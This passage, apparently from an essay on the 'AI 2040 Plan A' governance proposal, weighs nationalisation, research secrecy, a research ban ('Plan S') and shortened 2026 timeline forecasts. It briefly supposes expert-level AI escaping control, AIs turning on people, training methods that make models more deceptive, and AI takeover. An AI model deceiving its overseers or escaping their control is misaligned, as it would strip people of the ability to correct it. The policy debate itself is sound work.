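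Owning capital would protect citizens more than receiving only cash. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* argues that ownership, either individual or through a public fund, gives people more control over companies' assets. At the extreme, each citizen would own particular machines fitted with a kill switch. Plan A ties people's income to compute but doesn't give them a way to switch any of it off.

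### Political will and nationalisation

The most common objection is that the plan assumes its hardest step will happen. A reader commenting on the announcement points out that by 2028 American leaders would have to accept that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy is inseparable from policy towards China. Most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects. The halt would also hurt investors, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion expects a huge fall in the stock market when governments announce it. Another reader, in a separate discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, suspects that much of it is "too 'out there'" to persuade policymakers.

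Alexander admits that the scenario assumes the United States will act wisely. In its defence, he argues that governments often adopt whatever plausible plan is ready when a crisis comes, so someone should have one ready. The scenario also expects AI forecasters to make politicians better informed, but politicians have to adopt the plan before most of those forecasters exist, so the forecasters can't be the reason they adopt it.

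Kokotajlo now favours an easier beginning, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match the rules. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research.

The reader who doubts the politics also asks why a worried government would leave AI companies in private hands. Presidential candidates in the scenario compete to offer dramatic ideas about AI, and taking over unpopular companies would be more dramatic than regulating them. The reader thinks the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, could provide the authority. A government that thought AI was dangerous enough to require a deal with China would probably also think it was too dangerous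 to leave to shareholders.

Nationalisation would undo part of the plan, because it would merge several rival American developers into one under the president. That would bring the country close to the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where a small committee directs the only aligned superintelligence. The best defence of the plan is that total research transparency binds governments as well as companies. Foreign inspectors could still see what a nationalised project was training its AI to do, and developers in other countries would still have comparable models. But Americans would have much less protection against a president who openly gave the AI unlawful orders.

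### Whether small groups could catch up

One reader objects to publishing the research, fearing that somebody will discover a method so efficient that superintelligence can run on modest hardware. If the method were public, people could use it outside the large data centres that inspectors watch. The reader would make spreading advanced AI research a serious crime and let only people with security clearance see it, as governments already do with nuclear weapons.

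Kokotajlo says he is open to a stricter version if it has enough political support and someone can reduce its drawbacks. But limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant notes that secrecy shared by two governments might not last either. If both had an extremely efficient method, each could secretly build superintelligence on a few hidden chips, and neither could be sure the other wasn't.

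AI 2040 Plan A also predicts that publication will slow the search for new methods, because companies can't profit much from discoveries they have to give away. This is doubtful, because academics publish for prestige, and AI companies once attracted researchers by letting them do the same. Dean, one of the plan's authors, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in research has to come from regulation, not transparency alone.

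A critic imagines how that regulation might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and companies elsewhere copy it. American regulators spend months on complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre that harms fish, and by the time they notice that the method may make models more deceptive, everyone is using it. The critic thinks such a system could slow research by half at most. The example is invented, but the difficulty is real. Regulators have to assess a new idea before they know whether it is dangerous, which is harder than finding a chip, as inspectors do.

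### Plan S and a longer halt

If regulators can't assess new methods in time, governments could ban large-scale AI research altogether. AI 2040 Plan A includes this option as Plan S, and its six-month halt in 2029 is a short version of it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a similar agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but keep today's safe AI available. Governments could enforce a ban with declarations and physical inspections, without seeing inside each other's computers.

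In the LessWrong discussion, the authors call Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". They mainly worry that the agreement would eventually break down. If chip factories kept running in the meantime, the race would restart with far more compute. Plan S would also give a secret project more of an advantage. A hidden data centre with 100,000 chips matters little when billions of expert-level AIs are working openly, but it could be decisive if everyone else had stopped.

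Some readers would solve the first problem by destroying many of the chips and the machines that make them. One estimates that it would take 10–20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would leave time to negotiate another deal. That reader also argues that a secret project would struggle, since AI chips mostly wear out after about five years and the major powers would probably discover and bomb it. Kokotajlo replies that this version may be at least as good as Plan A, but he isn't sure.

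The choice depends largely on how people expect to use the extra time. Plan A uses expert-level AIs to study alignment and cure diseases, so stopping earlier would give up that help. The reader who wants to dismantle the chip industry hopes that a century of ordinary progress would leave the great powers as friendly as France and Germany are now. Anyone who thinks even a well-supervised expert-level AI could escape control should prefer Plan S. There is more reason to prefer Plan A if treaties rarely last, or if people who are ill now have a strong claim to faster cures.

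### The authors' odds and the November 2026 forecasts

The authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%, which Rodriguez and Cox compare to Russian roulette. Together, these figures imply about a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo still considers the alternatives worse. He thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people, and he doesn't expect researchers to solve alignment in time.

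The schedule has become harder to keep since July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. METR then published its estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In Plan A's scenario, AI speeds up research by a factor of only 1.2 in 2027.

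Every forecaster in the November update now expects an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Plan A doesn't allow AI to reach that level until the mid-2030s, after years of inspections and shared research. If the new forecasts are right, a president who waited until 2029 to halt development would be too late to keep AI from reaching it.

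The halt would therefore have to come in 2027, probably before the monitoring equipment was ready. If engineers began now and needed one or two years, they would finish between late 2027 and late 2028. Governments would have to start with a cruder agreement, using declarations and inspectors to confirm that large training runs had stopped. They would begin with Plan S and decide later whether to move to Plan A. The advantage of an earlier halt is that there would be fewer chips to find and less new compute to destroy if the deal failed.

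The forecasts could easily change again, because they rest heavily on one estimate for one company. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that there are many sceptics, but also that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6–12 months and wants a pause. Alexander says the authors always regarded their dates as provisional and would recommend going slower or faster if the evidence changed.
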